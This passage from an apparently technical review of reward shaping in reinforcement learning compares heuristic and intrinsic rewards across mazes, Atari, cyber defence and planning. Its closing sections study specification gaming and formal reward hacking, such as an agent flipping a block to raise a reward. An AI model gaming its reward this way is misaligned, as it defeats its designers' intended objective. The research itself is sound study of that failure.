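Edmondson and Petrick used two simple navigation tasks. Frozen Lake is a grid of ice and holes, and in Point Maze the agent moves a ball by applying a force to it. In both, agents without a heuristic usually take a diagonal route to the goal. The researchers wrote a heuristic that leads along two edges of the map instead, so that they could tell from an agent's route whether it was following the heuristic. The program reversed the sign of the heuristic reward with probability $e$, which made good moves look bad and vice versa. They trained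 each algorithm 15 times at each error rate $e$ from 0 to 0.5, in steps of 0.1.

The four algorithms were Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for each state and action; DQN, which replaces that table with a neural network; PPO; and soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the policy for staying random. The last column of the table gives the error rate above which Edmondson and Petrick judged training unstable.

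| Algorithm | Task | Reuses stored experience? | Unstable above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Frozen Lake | No | 0.35 |
| DQN | Frozen Lake | Yes | 0.1 |
| PPO | Point Maze | No | 0.3 |
| SAC | Point Maze | Yes | 0.2 |

Training often succeeded even when it was unstable. At error rates up to 0.3, only one of the 60 DQN runs had failed to learn a good policy after 10,000 episodes. Q-learning took about twice as long to learn at an error rate of 0.1, but became unlikely to find a policy only as the rate approached 0.4. PPO learned at roughly the same speed up to 0.3 and collapsed completely at 0.5. SAC couldn't learn reliably at 0.4.

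Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this pattern. If the sign is wrong with probability $e$, the average heuristic reward is $(1-2e)$ times the correct one. That leaves 80% of the signal at an error rate of 0.1, 40% at 0.3, 20% at 0.4 and nothing at 0.5. The number of samples needed to average out the errors is proportional to $e(1-e)/(1-2e)^2$, which grows by a factor of about 4.6 between 0.3 and 0.4, so one would expect a sharp decline around 0.4.

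DQN and SAC were less tolerant of wrong signs in the heuristic reward than the other algorithm on the same task. Edmondson and Petrick think this is because both store each step with its heuristic reward and train on it repeatedly, so a single wrong sign counts many times. They suggest recalculating the heuristic at every update but didn't test this.

These results are encouraging only for errors that average out. When a designer reverses the sign of the distance term, as two of the graduate students in Lee and colleagues' study did, the heuristic is wrong on every step, and more samples reinforce the mistake. Similarly, the distance reward misleads the agent in the same way each time it reaches the wall. The experiments also didn't test error rates above 0.5.

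The algorithms differed in what remained of the heuristic after training. SAC tried the diagonal in some evaluations during training, but its final policy kept to the edges. It reached the goal by a longer route than necessary, a loss that a measure of success alone would not show. PPO used both routes when it sampled actions from its policy. When it always used the average action, it took only the diagonal, which it had never followed during training. Edmondson and Petrick do not explain this.

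### Bonuses that never fade

The count bonus in the waiting example does no lasting harm because it fades. But a reward for surprise can stay at one bit per toss of a fair coin. If that reward had a weight of 1.2, watching the coin would be worth the same as the constant heuristic reward, and the agent would never finish.

This is known as the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about a television that changes to a random channel whenever the agent presses a button. Burda and colleagues hadn't noticed the problem in their curiosity experiments on games, so they built a 3D maze with nine rooms to test for it. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

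PPO alone did not find the goal in any trial. With a curiosity reward added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. Burda and colleagues then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. This drastically slowed learning, both with random features and with features from an inverse model like the one in ICM. With long enough training, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently, so the TV only delayed them. Burda and colleagues don't report how many agents never recovered.

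The inverse model was supposed to make ICM ignore irrelevant noise, such as leaves moving in a breeze. It probably fails to filter out the TV because the agent controls when the picture changes. A new picture is good evidence that the agent has just pressed the button, so information from the screen helps the inverse model infer the agent's action.

Hou and colleagues tested this kind of noise in a version of Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill. They added an action that freezes the car and shows the agent random numbers. The table gives the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that agents visited during training, averaged over five runs.

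| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity with an inverse model | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

Curiosity with an inverse model lost the most, which fits the explanation above. The last row is Hou and colleagues' own method, Learning Progress Monitoring. It pays the agent for improvements in its predictions:

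$$f_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon_t^{\text{old}}\right] - \varepsilon_t^{\text{new}},$$

where $\varepsilon_t^{\text{new}}$ is the logarithm of the current model's squared prediction error. A second network estimates $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_t^{\text{old}}]$, the error to expect from the model as it was before its last update. On a random TV the error stays high but stops falling, so the two terms cancel on average and the bonus fades.

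But in Mountain Car without noise, learning progress covered less ground than two of the other rewards. Coverage is also only indirect evidence about final performance. Hou and colleagues measured game scores in a set of Atari games, where they added noise by making idle actions trigger random pictures. With the noise, the score for learning progress fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME, the bonus that did best in the normal version of Space Invaders, lost its entire score.

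RND's fixed target protects it from random outcomes, but noise can still create observations that the agent has never seen. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested this in a four-room maze by adding a random number from 0 to 11 to the agent's observations in one room. The success rate of PPO with RND fell by about 11%, compared with about 8% for SGCRL, a method that trains an agent to reach a single goal. The RND agent spent two to four times as long in the noisy room.

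That noise could take only a limited number of values, so the whole maze had 371 possible states and the RND bonus would eventually have faded. Random pictures on a screen can supply practically unlimited new observations. Hou and colleagues still describe exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem, and *CIG* (2026), which proposes a newer exploration method, still tests agents with distractors they can trigger.

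Burda and colleagues point out that prediction error can also persist without true randomness if the learning algorithm is poor or information about the state is missing. They also trained an agent to play Pong using curiosity alone. Its games kept getting longer after its score had levelled off, and they concluded that it was maximising the number of bounces rather than its score.

### When a bonus helps in one game and hurts in another

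Much of the early work on exploration bonuses in Atari games focused on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very sparse. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the gains on that game carried over to others. Each method used the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and trained for 200 million frames, with five random seeds.

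Taïga and colleagues compared the exploration bonuses pseudo-counts, ICM and RND with ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action some of the time. The probability of a random action fell from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames. They tuned each bonus for its final score on Montezuma's Revenge and used the same settings in the other games.

- *Montezuma's Revenge.* ε-greedy exploration did poorly. The other methods consistently reached 2,500 points, and one version of pseudo-counts reached 5,000.
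- *Five other games considered hard to explore* (Freeway, Gravitar, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture). The bonuses had no visible advantage over ε-greedy exploration, which beat them by a wide margin on Gravitar.
- *Games considered easy to explore*, including Asterix, Beam Rider, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy exploration in every game except Seaquest. RND and ICM matched it but didn't beat it.

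Pseudo-counts thus gave the best results on the game used for tuning and some of the worst on the easy games. The waiting example suggests why. When the task reward is very hard to find, a large bonus does little harm because the agent has nothing else to collect. In an easier game, the same bonus can draw the agent away from points it could score from the start. Taïga and colleagues likewise say that a bonus can do harm by "skewing the reward landscape".

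The experiments also included NoisyNets, which explores by adding random noise to the network's weights and trains on the game score alone. On the easy games it always did at least as well as ε-greedy exploration, though on Montezuma's Revenge it did worse than the best bonus. The easy-game results support the idea that the added reward caused the harm, because NoisyNets changes how the agent explores but not what it is trying to maximise.

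The study has important limits. Taïga and colleagues used the RND bonus without other techniques that had been critical to its original results, and they trained for only an eighth as long as the 1.6-billion-frame RND experiment mentioned earlier. An agent that did badly at 200 million frames may have needed more time, or the bonus may have changed its best policy, and we can't tell which from the scores. A version of the study published the next year, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taiga, 2020), suggests that changes in the agents' architecture may explain recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge better than improved exploration does.

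A bonus can fail to direct exploration at all. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested a bonus for prediction error in 14 Atari games and found that it lowered the score in Q\*bert. The environment changed dramatically during the game and the predictor was slow to adapt, so the agent received about the same bonus in nearly every state. Such a bonus doesn't steer the agent towards any particular state, but it still competes with the game score.

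### Looking at what the agent does

Scores can show that an agent did worse, but not what it did instead, so in *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) recorded where trained agents went. They compared PPO alone with PPO plus state counts, maximum entropy or ICM, in the same four MiniGrid tasks as Kayal and colleagues and a smaller version of DoorKey. They ran each combination ten times and tuned the weight of the intrinsic reward separately for each map.

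PPO could learn most of these maps without help, which gave them a baseline to compare behaviour with. They ran each trained agent for 5,000 steps on ten versions of a map and counted how often it visited each square. If $S_{ij}$ is the count for one agent, $S'_{ij}$ is the count for the baseline and $N$ is the number of steps, the policy divergence is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\left|S_{ij} - S'_{ij}\right|.$$

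The divergence is 0 if the two agents visit every square equally often and 2 if they have no squares in common. The table shows the average divergence on the four maps the baseline could learn, along with the effect on the task reward.

| Map | Effect on task reward | State count | Maximum entropy | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8 × 8 | Learned sooner, most clearly with state counts | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
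| Empty room | Learned slightly sooner, except with ICM | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| FourRooms | Lower with all three | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Red and blue doors | Higher with state counts and ICM, lower with maximum entropy | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

The added rewards often helped. In the small DoorKey map, PPO alone failed in two of ten runs and averaged about 0.78 at the end, compared with a maximum of around 0.95. PPO alone also failed twice in the task with a red and a blue door, while state counts and ICM succeeded in all ten runs. On the large DoorKey map, only the state-count agents learned anything, in four of ten runs.

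FourRooms was the exception. The baseline agent learned to move from room to room and favoured the shorter route to the goal. The agents with maximum entropy and ICM spent much of their early training in or near the first room, and at the end they were still exploring inside rooms instead of looking for the goal. They covered no more of the map than the baseline did. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that the intrinsic rewards probably distracted the agents from the task. The agent with state counts came closest to the baseline but scored slightly lower. In Kayal and colleagues' experiments, agents with state counts had found the FourRooms reward for the third time much sooner than agents using PPO alone, so an early advantage may not last.

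The bonus's weight may have contributed to this. In FourRooms, state counts had a weight of 1, so the bonus was $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the task reward was at most 1. By the rule from the waiting example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus competes with a reward of 1 until it falls below 0.01, which takes 10,000 visits. This is a rough estimate, because real exploration is more complicated than waiting in one place.

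The paper gives three different figures for the length of training: 20.48 million, 10 million and 2 million frames. The listed settings are 16 parallel environments, 128 frames per round and 1,000 rounds, which comes to 2.05 million frames if each environment runs for 128 frames per round. With 2.05 million frames, at most about 200 states could have received 10,000 visits each, and training would have been only a twentieth as long as in Kayal and colleagues' study. If training was that short, lost time could explain much of the result, and the state-count agents might have caught up with more training. More training would be less certain to help the maximum-entropy agents, because their reward has no count that makes it fade.

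High divergence isn't necessarily bad. In the empty room, the agent trained with the maximum entropy reward had a divergence of 0.77 but took a nearly perfect route, while the baseline sometimes took unnecessary turns. With the red and blue doors, the agent trained with the same reward had a divergence of 0.99 because it learned to open the red door and then seemed to ignore the blue one. The table doesn't include the divergence between two baseline agents with different random seeds, so it is hard to tell how much of each figure is due to chance rather than the added reward.

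Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also tested each intrinsic reward with a correction called Generalized Reward Matching, which guarantees that the best policy stays the same. In FourRooms, the correction lowered the divergence to 0.67 for maximum entropy and 0.74 for ICM, but raised it to 0.72 for state counts. The number of successful runs with state counts fell from ten to seven with the red and blue doors, but rose from four to six on the large DoorKey map. These mixed results suggest that a changed optimum was not the only problem. The correction preserves the best policy, but the agents may have run out of training before they found it.

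## What do experiments find when the rewards are compared on the same task?

A common claim is that agents learn faster at first with heuristic rewards but eventually perform better with intrinsic rewards. If that were right, the two learning curves would cross. Testing this requires training agents with each kind of reward on the same task, with the same algorithm, and measuring task reward until both curves are flat.

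Few experiments do all of this. Large benchmarks tend to focus on one kind of reward. For example, Lee and colleagues test heuristic rewards on 29 robot tasks, and Chen and colleagues test intrinsic rewards on Atari games. Two smaller studies compared both kinds, one in mazes and similar puzzles and the other in cyber defence, and neither found a crossing. Other studies compare a heuristic reward with a sparse one, which at least tests whether heuristic rewards lower final performance.

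### Distance rewards and curiosity in mazes

Trott and colleagues found that PPO with a distance reward got stuck in a walled maze. They also tested a corrected distance reward, ICM and RND. The ICM and RND agents received their intrinsic reward on top of a sparse reward for reaching the goal.

The correction, called Sibling Rivalry, makes two attempts with the same policy, start and goal. If one attempt ends in state $s$ and its sibling ends in state $\bar{s}$, the reward for the attempt that ended in $s$ is

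$$r' = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(s, g) \leq \delta, \\ \min\left[0,\; -d(s,g) + d(s,\bar{s})\right] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An attempt therefore gets a higher reward by ending close to the goal or far from its sibling. In the earlier wall example, the plain distance reward was −1 for stopping at the wall and −3 for getting halfway around it. If two siblings end in those places, three metres apart, both get a corrected reward of 0. If both stop at the wall, 0.1 metres apart, each gets −0.9, so a policy that always heads for the wall now does worse than one that varies.

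Sibling Rivalry also excludes from training the attempt that ended closer to the goal, unless that attempt succeeded or ended within a set distance $\varepsilon$ of the other attempt. This keeps the policy from drifting back to the wall.

Trott and colleagues compared the rewards on three tasks, with five training runs each. In the point maze, the agent knows its own coordinates and the goal's but can't see the walls. In the ant maze, a simulated four-legged robot has to get around a U-shaped bend. In the bit-flipping task, the agent moves over a 13 × 13 grid and switches pixels on or off to copy a pattern. The distance in this task is the number of wrong pixels. The table shows how many runs found the goal, or whether the agents learned the task.

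| Task | Plain distance | Corrected distance | ICM | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Ant maze | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | – |
| Bit flipping | No progress | Learned | Not learned | – |

In the point maze, the agent trained with the plain distance reward learned to follow a corridor that took it near the goal, and then it stayed there. It moved closer to the goal, but its task reward remained at zero, so the heuristic reward did not speed up learning of the task even at the start.

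The distance reward also created a local optimum in the bit-flipping task, even though that task has no walls. If the target pattern has 30 of its 169 pixels switched on, an agent that starts from a blank grid and switches on a random pixel moves further from the target 82% of the time, so it soon learns never to switch any on. Trott and colleagues saw the same failure in a Minecraft building task, where agents stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with Sibling Rivalry learned to build the target structures accurately.

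The failure on bit flipping also depended on the algorithm. DQN, which forces the agent to take some random actions, gradually learned the task from the distance reward if it received that reward at every step instead of only at the end of an episode.

ICM may have done poorly in the mazes because it measures novelty by prediction error. In the point maze, each move changes the agent's coordinates by a predictable amount unless the agent hits a wall, so prediction errors probably shrink quickly even in places the agent has hardly explored. Trott and colleagues also tried a bonus for the number of different regions the agent visited in an episode. This bonus helped agents find the goal, and they needed slightly less experience than with Sibling Rivalry but solved the mazes less consistently. A novelty reward can therefore work in these mazes if the program can recognise a new place.

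### Curiosity and redesigned penalties in cyber defence

In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) trained agents to defend a simulated company network from the CAGE Challenge 2 competition. The attacker starts on a user's computer and tries to reach a critical server through the company's enterprise servers. The task reward consists of penalties. The defender loses 0.1 for a compromised user machine, 1 for a compromised enterprise server and 10 when the attacker disrupts the critical server. It also loses 1 for restoring a machine to its original state.

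The baseline was the winning entry in the competition, which combined PPO with a fixed rule for choosing decoys. Bates and colleagues changed its rewards in three ways:

- *Size.* They divided all penalties by ten, multiplied them all by ten, or multiplied only the two larger penalties by ten.
- *Frequency.* They paid the agent 0.1 or 1 on each step that would otherwise have had a reward of zero.
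- *Curiosity.* They kept the original penalties and added ICM.

Each version was trained 15 times for 75,000 episodes and tested for 1,000 episodes. The table shows average scores for 100-step episodes, always calculated with the original penalties. The attacker Bline is given the network's layout and heads almost straight for the critical server, while Meander explores each part of the network before moving on.

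| Training reward | Against Bline | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Original penalties | −15.99 | −17.00 |
| All penalties ÷ 10 | −15.95 | −43.70 |
| All penalties × 10 | −16.13 | −17.24 |
| Larger penalties × 10 | −15.68 | −42.21 |
| +0.1 on zero-reward steps | −15.46 | −17.01 |
| +1 on zero-reward steps | −15.85 | −17.21 |
| Original penalties and ICM | −18.13 | −18.97 |

Against Bline, both versions with larger penalties learned fastest during the first 10,000 episodes, and their final performance was level with the baseline's. The positive rewards made little difference, even though the agent received them often.

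Two of the changes, dividing every penalty by ten and multiplying only the larger penalties, made performance against Meander much worse. Dividing every penalty by ten doesn't change which policies are best, so training must have failed to find a good one. Bates and colleagues suggest that the smaller penalties gave too weak a signal. Multiplying only the larger penalties could have changed the best policy. The penalty for restoring a machine originally equalled the penalty for leaving a user machine compromised for 10 steps, and the new values raise this to 100 steps, the whole episode. But performance levelled off at around −43 with both changes, so the agents may have settled on similar policies for a reason unrelated to this ratio.

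The ICM agents scored about 13% worse than the baseline against Bline and 12% worse against Meander. They learned no faster, and their average scores were lower throughout training. Bates and colleagues think that the baseline may already have learned every strategy it could, partly because the fixed rule for decoys left less to explore. Hicks, Mavroudis and others had reported large benefits from curiosity against Bline in earlier versions of the challenge. Bug fixes since then may have removed unusual strategies that curiosity had helped agents find.

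*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) also suggests that an exploration bonus helps most when the agent has something left to discover. In a memory task called MemoryS13, some types of neural network usually found a good strategy without the bonus, and adding it did little for them. Other networks failed without the bonus but succeeded with it. In another task, MysteryPath, the effect of the bonus depended heavily on the type of network when rewards were sparse, and much less when they were dense. The bonus also made a policy without memory perform worse on the sparse version.

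### Do designed rewards settle lower than sparse ones?

In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues, 2026), agents trained on a sparse reward caught up with agents trained on heuristic rewards but did not overtake them. If heuristic rewards generally lowered final performance, the sparse-reward agents should have pulled ahead, given enough time. The agent's task is to line up a crystal with an X-ray beam. It sees the pattern of spots the crystal produces and rotates the crystal by up to 10 degrees around each of two axes. It succeeds if it gets within 5 degrees of a target orientation in 50 steps.

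The dense reward at step $t$ is

$$R_t = \frac{100\,(d_{t-1}-d_t)}{d_0\sqrt{t}},$$

where $d_t$ is the angle still to go and $d_0$ is the angle at the start. The agent gets another 100 for reaching the target. The sparse version replaces $R_t$ with −1 on every step, which tells the agent nothing about direction. Over five training runs, agents with the dense reward learned faster, but those with the sparse reward reached the same performance by the end. The learning algorithm was DrM, a method for learning from images.

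The dense reward gives the agent little reason to do anything except reach the target. If it starts 50 degrees away and goes straight there in five steps, it collects about 165. Because of the $\sqrt{t}$, it could also collect a small net reward by moving back and forth. It would gain 20 for moving 10 degrees closer on the first step and lose only 14 for moving back on the second, but 50 steps of this would add up to only about 11.

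*Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning* (Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) also found little difference between its best designs and a terminal reward, which the agent receives only at the end. The experiments used nine groups of problems from the 2023 International Planning Competition, in which the agent must find a sequence of actions that achieves a list of sub-goals, such as stacking blocks in a certain order. The researchers trained PPO with eight reward designs, plus one method that learns from preferences between solutions, and ran each three times. The table shows the share of problems that five of the designs solved.

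| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Potential-based, from a planning heuristic | 41.6% |
| Terminal: number of sub-goals achieved at the end | 40.4% |
| Incremental: change in the number of sub-goals achieved | 39.5% |
| Improvement on the best state so far | 32.6% |
| Relative: change divided by the number already achieved | 28.1% |

The incremental reward performed much like the terminal one. If an agent goes from two sub-goals to five, its incremental rewards add up to three whatever route it takes. Without discounting, the two rewards therefore rank all solutions to a given problem in the same order, which helps to explain their similar performance. With the potential-based reward, the agent solved slightly more problems, but its solutions were often much longer.

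The relative reward has a more serious flaw. Going from one achieved sub-goal to two adds 1 to the agent's reward, but going back subtracts only 0.5, so an agent could accumulate reward by repeatedly achieving and undoing the same sub-goal. Shuhailo and colleagues don't report whether agents did this.

Two other studies found that a simpler reward led to better final policies. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024), robots received a constant negative reward on every step until they reached a goal. They were trained using SAC with camera images, in simulation and for nearly 200 hours on real robots. The policies could be better than those trained with a guiding reward, even by measures designed for the guiding reward. This required the untrained policy to reach the goal often enough by chance.

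Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, returned to network defence to test how dense rewards affect an agent's performance. They say earlier work had not investigated this, and they describe their own 2023 results as inconclusive. They trained each agent 25 times in a simple simulator, Yawning Titan, with networks of 2 to 50 machines. They scored agents trained on different rewards by the number of machines the attacker had compromised, including any that the defender restored before the end of the step, so a lower score is better. The table averages these scores over all network sizes and over different orders of play between attacker and defender.

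| Training reward | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 1.12 |
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 1.48 |
| −1 for each compromised machine, plus action costs | 6.21 | 5.44 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 | 3.80 |
| −1 if all machines are compromised | 10.29 | 5.98 |

With 50 machines and the attacker moving first, all 25 PPO runs with the simple +1 reward found the best possible policy, and none of the runs with dense penalties did. But this "sparse" reward isn't hard to find, because every episode starts with the network uncompromised or nearly so. Bates and colleagues give this as part of the explanation for the result and don't claim that sparse rewards are always better. The reward that penalises only a total loss shows how a sparse reward can fail, because the penalty becomes rarer as the agent improves and leaves it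 less to learn from.

### The results side by side

| Study | Task and algorithm | Runs | Early learning | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trott and colleagues | Mazes, PPO | 5 | Plain distance reward never succeeded | Corrected distance reward best, then ICM |
| Bates and colleagues, 2023 | Network defence, PPO | 15 | Larger penalties faster against Bline; ICM no faster | Redesigned penalties mostly equal, twice much worse; ICM worse |
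| Oppliger and colleagues | Crystal alignment, DrM | 5 | Dense reward faster | Equal |
| Shuhailo and colleagues | Planning, PPO | 3 | Not separated from final result | Best designs close to terminal reward |
| *Revisiting Sparse Rewards* | Robots, SAC | Several | Sparse reward needs some early successes | Sparse reward better |
| Bates and colleagues, 2026 | Network defence, PPO and DQN | 25 | Dense rewards less stable | Rewards for a clean network better |

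Heuristic rewards speed up early learning when they guide the agent well, as in crystal alignment, but not when they lead it into a trap, as in the mazes. Whether they also lower final performance depends on the task and the design of the reward. They clearly lowered it in the mazes and in Yawning Titan, but not in crystal alignment, and the best designs in planning did no harm.

The evidence that intrinsic rewards lead to better final performance is weaker. In a maze task, ICM reached the goal in a few runs and the plain distance reward never reached it, but a better heuristic beat both. In cyber defence, ICM improved no faster than the baseline at the start and performed worse at the end.

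### How a comparison can mislead

Trott and colleagues chose a different $\varepsilon$ for each task but kept ICM's weight at 0.01 throughout. In the point maze, they found that a high $\varepsilon$ led the agent back into the trap and a low one made it explore too much. The best ICM weight also varies between tasks, so ICM might have done better if it had been tuned as carefully. The 2023 cyber-defence study also did little to tune ICM. It took the settings from public code, and its only check on the scale was one short run with the curiosity reward 100 times larger, which didn't help.

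Algorithm settings can also favour one reward over another. Bates and colleagues (2026) subtracted a constant from the reward for a clean network. In theory this leaves the best policy unchanged, but it greatly affected how well PPO learned. The standard code limits the combined size of updates to the policy and to the neural network that predicts future reward. Large prediction errors used up most of that limit, leaving little for the policy. After they separated the two limits and adjusted other settings, most versions performed similarly. Someone using the standard code might have attributed the difference in performance to the reward.

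Stopping training early can give the wrong ranking for final performance. Suppose one agent's success rate after $t$ million steps is $0.8(1-e^{-t})$ and another's is $0.95(1-e^{-t/4})$. After 5 million steps, the first agent leads by 79% to 68%. After 15 million, it trails by 80% to 93%. In the crystal experiment, the agent with the dense reward learned faster, and stopping early would have made its final performance look better too. The planning study has the same problem because it measures how many problems an agent solves within ten passes through the training set. Its results can't rule out a slower agent overtaking a faster one later.

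These comparisons rest on few runs. In the ant maze, two of five ICM runs found the goal, compared with none of five for the plain distance reward. If the reward made no difference and two of the ten runs succeeded, both successes would fall in the same group 44% of the time. The evidence for Sibling Rivalry is stronger, because a split of five successes to none would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. In the planning study's block-stacking problems, the potential-based reward solved 70.2% and the terminal reward 62.9%, but the standard deviations were over 5 points and there were only three runs of each.

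Averages can also hide large differences between runs. On the 50-machine network with a random order of play, the simple +1 reward led to an average of 27 compromised machines, but its best run averaged 0.94. Someone who trained only three agents could have judged this reward very differently.

Training scores can be a misleading measure of how well an agent defends a network. In the 2023 study, giving the agent 1 point for each step without a penalty could add up to 100 points to a 100-step episode without improving its defence. Bates and colleagues avoided this by recording the original penalties separately. In their 2026 study, when the attacker moved first, agents penalised only for losing the whole network had an average training score of 0.0, the best possible, although an average of 9.3 machines were compromised. Agents penalised for each compromised machine had an average score of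 −492.9, but only 4.1 machines were compromised.

Even when agents are compared on the same score, the choice of score can favour one reward over another. The 2026 study also trained PPO on a faster version of the CAGE 2 network. Agents rewarded for keeping the attacker confined to the user machines had 1.29 compromised machines on average, compared with 1.41 for agents trained on the original penalties. But they did worse when measured by the original penalties, with a mean of −1.37 per step against −0.99. Their median on that measure was better, at −0.97 against −1.09.

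The agents differed in which servers they protected best. Those trained on the original penalties let the attacker disrupt the critical server 0.03 times per episode, compared with 0.28 for the others, but they let it have privileged access to enterprise servers 21.8 times per episode, compared with 1.3 for the others. Bates and colleagues suggest that if protecting the critical server is all that matters, the best strategy may be to sacrifice the enterprise servers, but they consider this strategy untenable in a real network.

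## When does pursuing the added reward defeat the designer's purpose?

An agent can score well on its task and still not do what its designer wanted, as the network defenders that sacrificed the enterprise servers did. An added reward can cause a different failure, in which the agent gives up task reward to collect more of the added one. Three levels help to tell these failures apart:

1. The intended objective is what the designer wants, such as a drawer that the robot opens without damaging anything.
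2. The task reward is the number that stands for this objective, such as 1 when the drawer passes a threshold.
3. The training reward is what the algorithm maximises, which is $r + \lambda f$ in the mixed objective.

An added reward makes the training reward differ from the task reward. Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes that difference, but the task reward can still differ from the intended objective if it was badly chosen.

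*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The agent was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. This reward described the intended final outcome poorly, so the agent could have made the same mistake without any added reward.

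A heuristic reward can bring training closer to the intended objective. The cabinet reward includes a penalty for large motor commands and a rule against "bad style", and neither affects the task reward. If the designer wants a gentle robot, an arm trained with these terms might open the drawer slightly less often and still serve the designer better. A loss of task reward is therefore strong evidence of a problem only if the task reward covers what the designer cares about.

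### Which pairs of rewards are hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that applies to either gap. Take two reward functions with expected returns $J_1$ and $J_2$, and a set of policies the agent might learn. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

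Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises one return and lowers the other. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is what the owner thinks each clean room is worth, and the proxy is the reward the robot receives.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
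| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone |

These answers are for a robot that either always cleans a room or never does. Many algorithms train policies that choose actions with some probability, and allowing such policies makes the first pair hackable too. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both rewards. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward.

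Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that a return is a weighted sum of visit counts:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a),$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Each reward function thus defines a direction in which visit counts have to change for its return to rise fastest. If the two directions differ at all, some small change of behaviour raises one return and lowers the other. An agent that can adjust its probabilities by tiny amounts can make that change. Considering only policies that are close to optimal, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't avoid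 the problem.

Applied to the mixed objective, the theorem leaves an added reward very little room. The combined return is $J_r + \lambda J_f$, and it ranks all policies as $J_r$ does only if

$$J_f(\pi) = k\,J_r(\pi) + c \quad\text{for every policy } \pi,$$

with constants $c$ and $k > -1/\lambda$. In other words, the added reward has to give every policy the same total, or else a total that changes in step with the task return. Potential-based rewards aim at the case of equal totals. Any other useful added reward makes the pair hackable, however small its weight. An intrinsic reward fits this argument only at a single moment in training, when the bonus for each state has a definite value, because the theorem doesn't cover rewards that depend on the agent's history.

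For a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, Skalse and colleagues found that unhackable pairs of rewards always exist, including pairs that don't rank the policies identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition of this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, the visit counts always lie on one line. If the task reward ranks one policy higher, a second reward that reverses the ranking makes the pair hackable, so an unhackable second reward must either give the same ranking or, trivially, rank both policies equally.

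Hackability also has no size. A bound on the actual loss follows from the fact that the best policy for the mixed objective, $\pi_\lambda$, must have at least as high a combined return as the best policy for the task, $\pi^*$:

$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_\lambda) \;\leq\; \lambda\left(J_f(\pi_\lambda) - J_f(\pi^*)\right).$$

The agent can't lose more task return than it gains in weighted added reward. If $f$ is between 0 and 1 at every step, the loss is at most $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$. Even when $\lambda$ is small, this bound may not rule out complete failure. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 1, which is the most the agent can lose in a task that gives a single reward of 1 for success.

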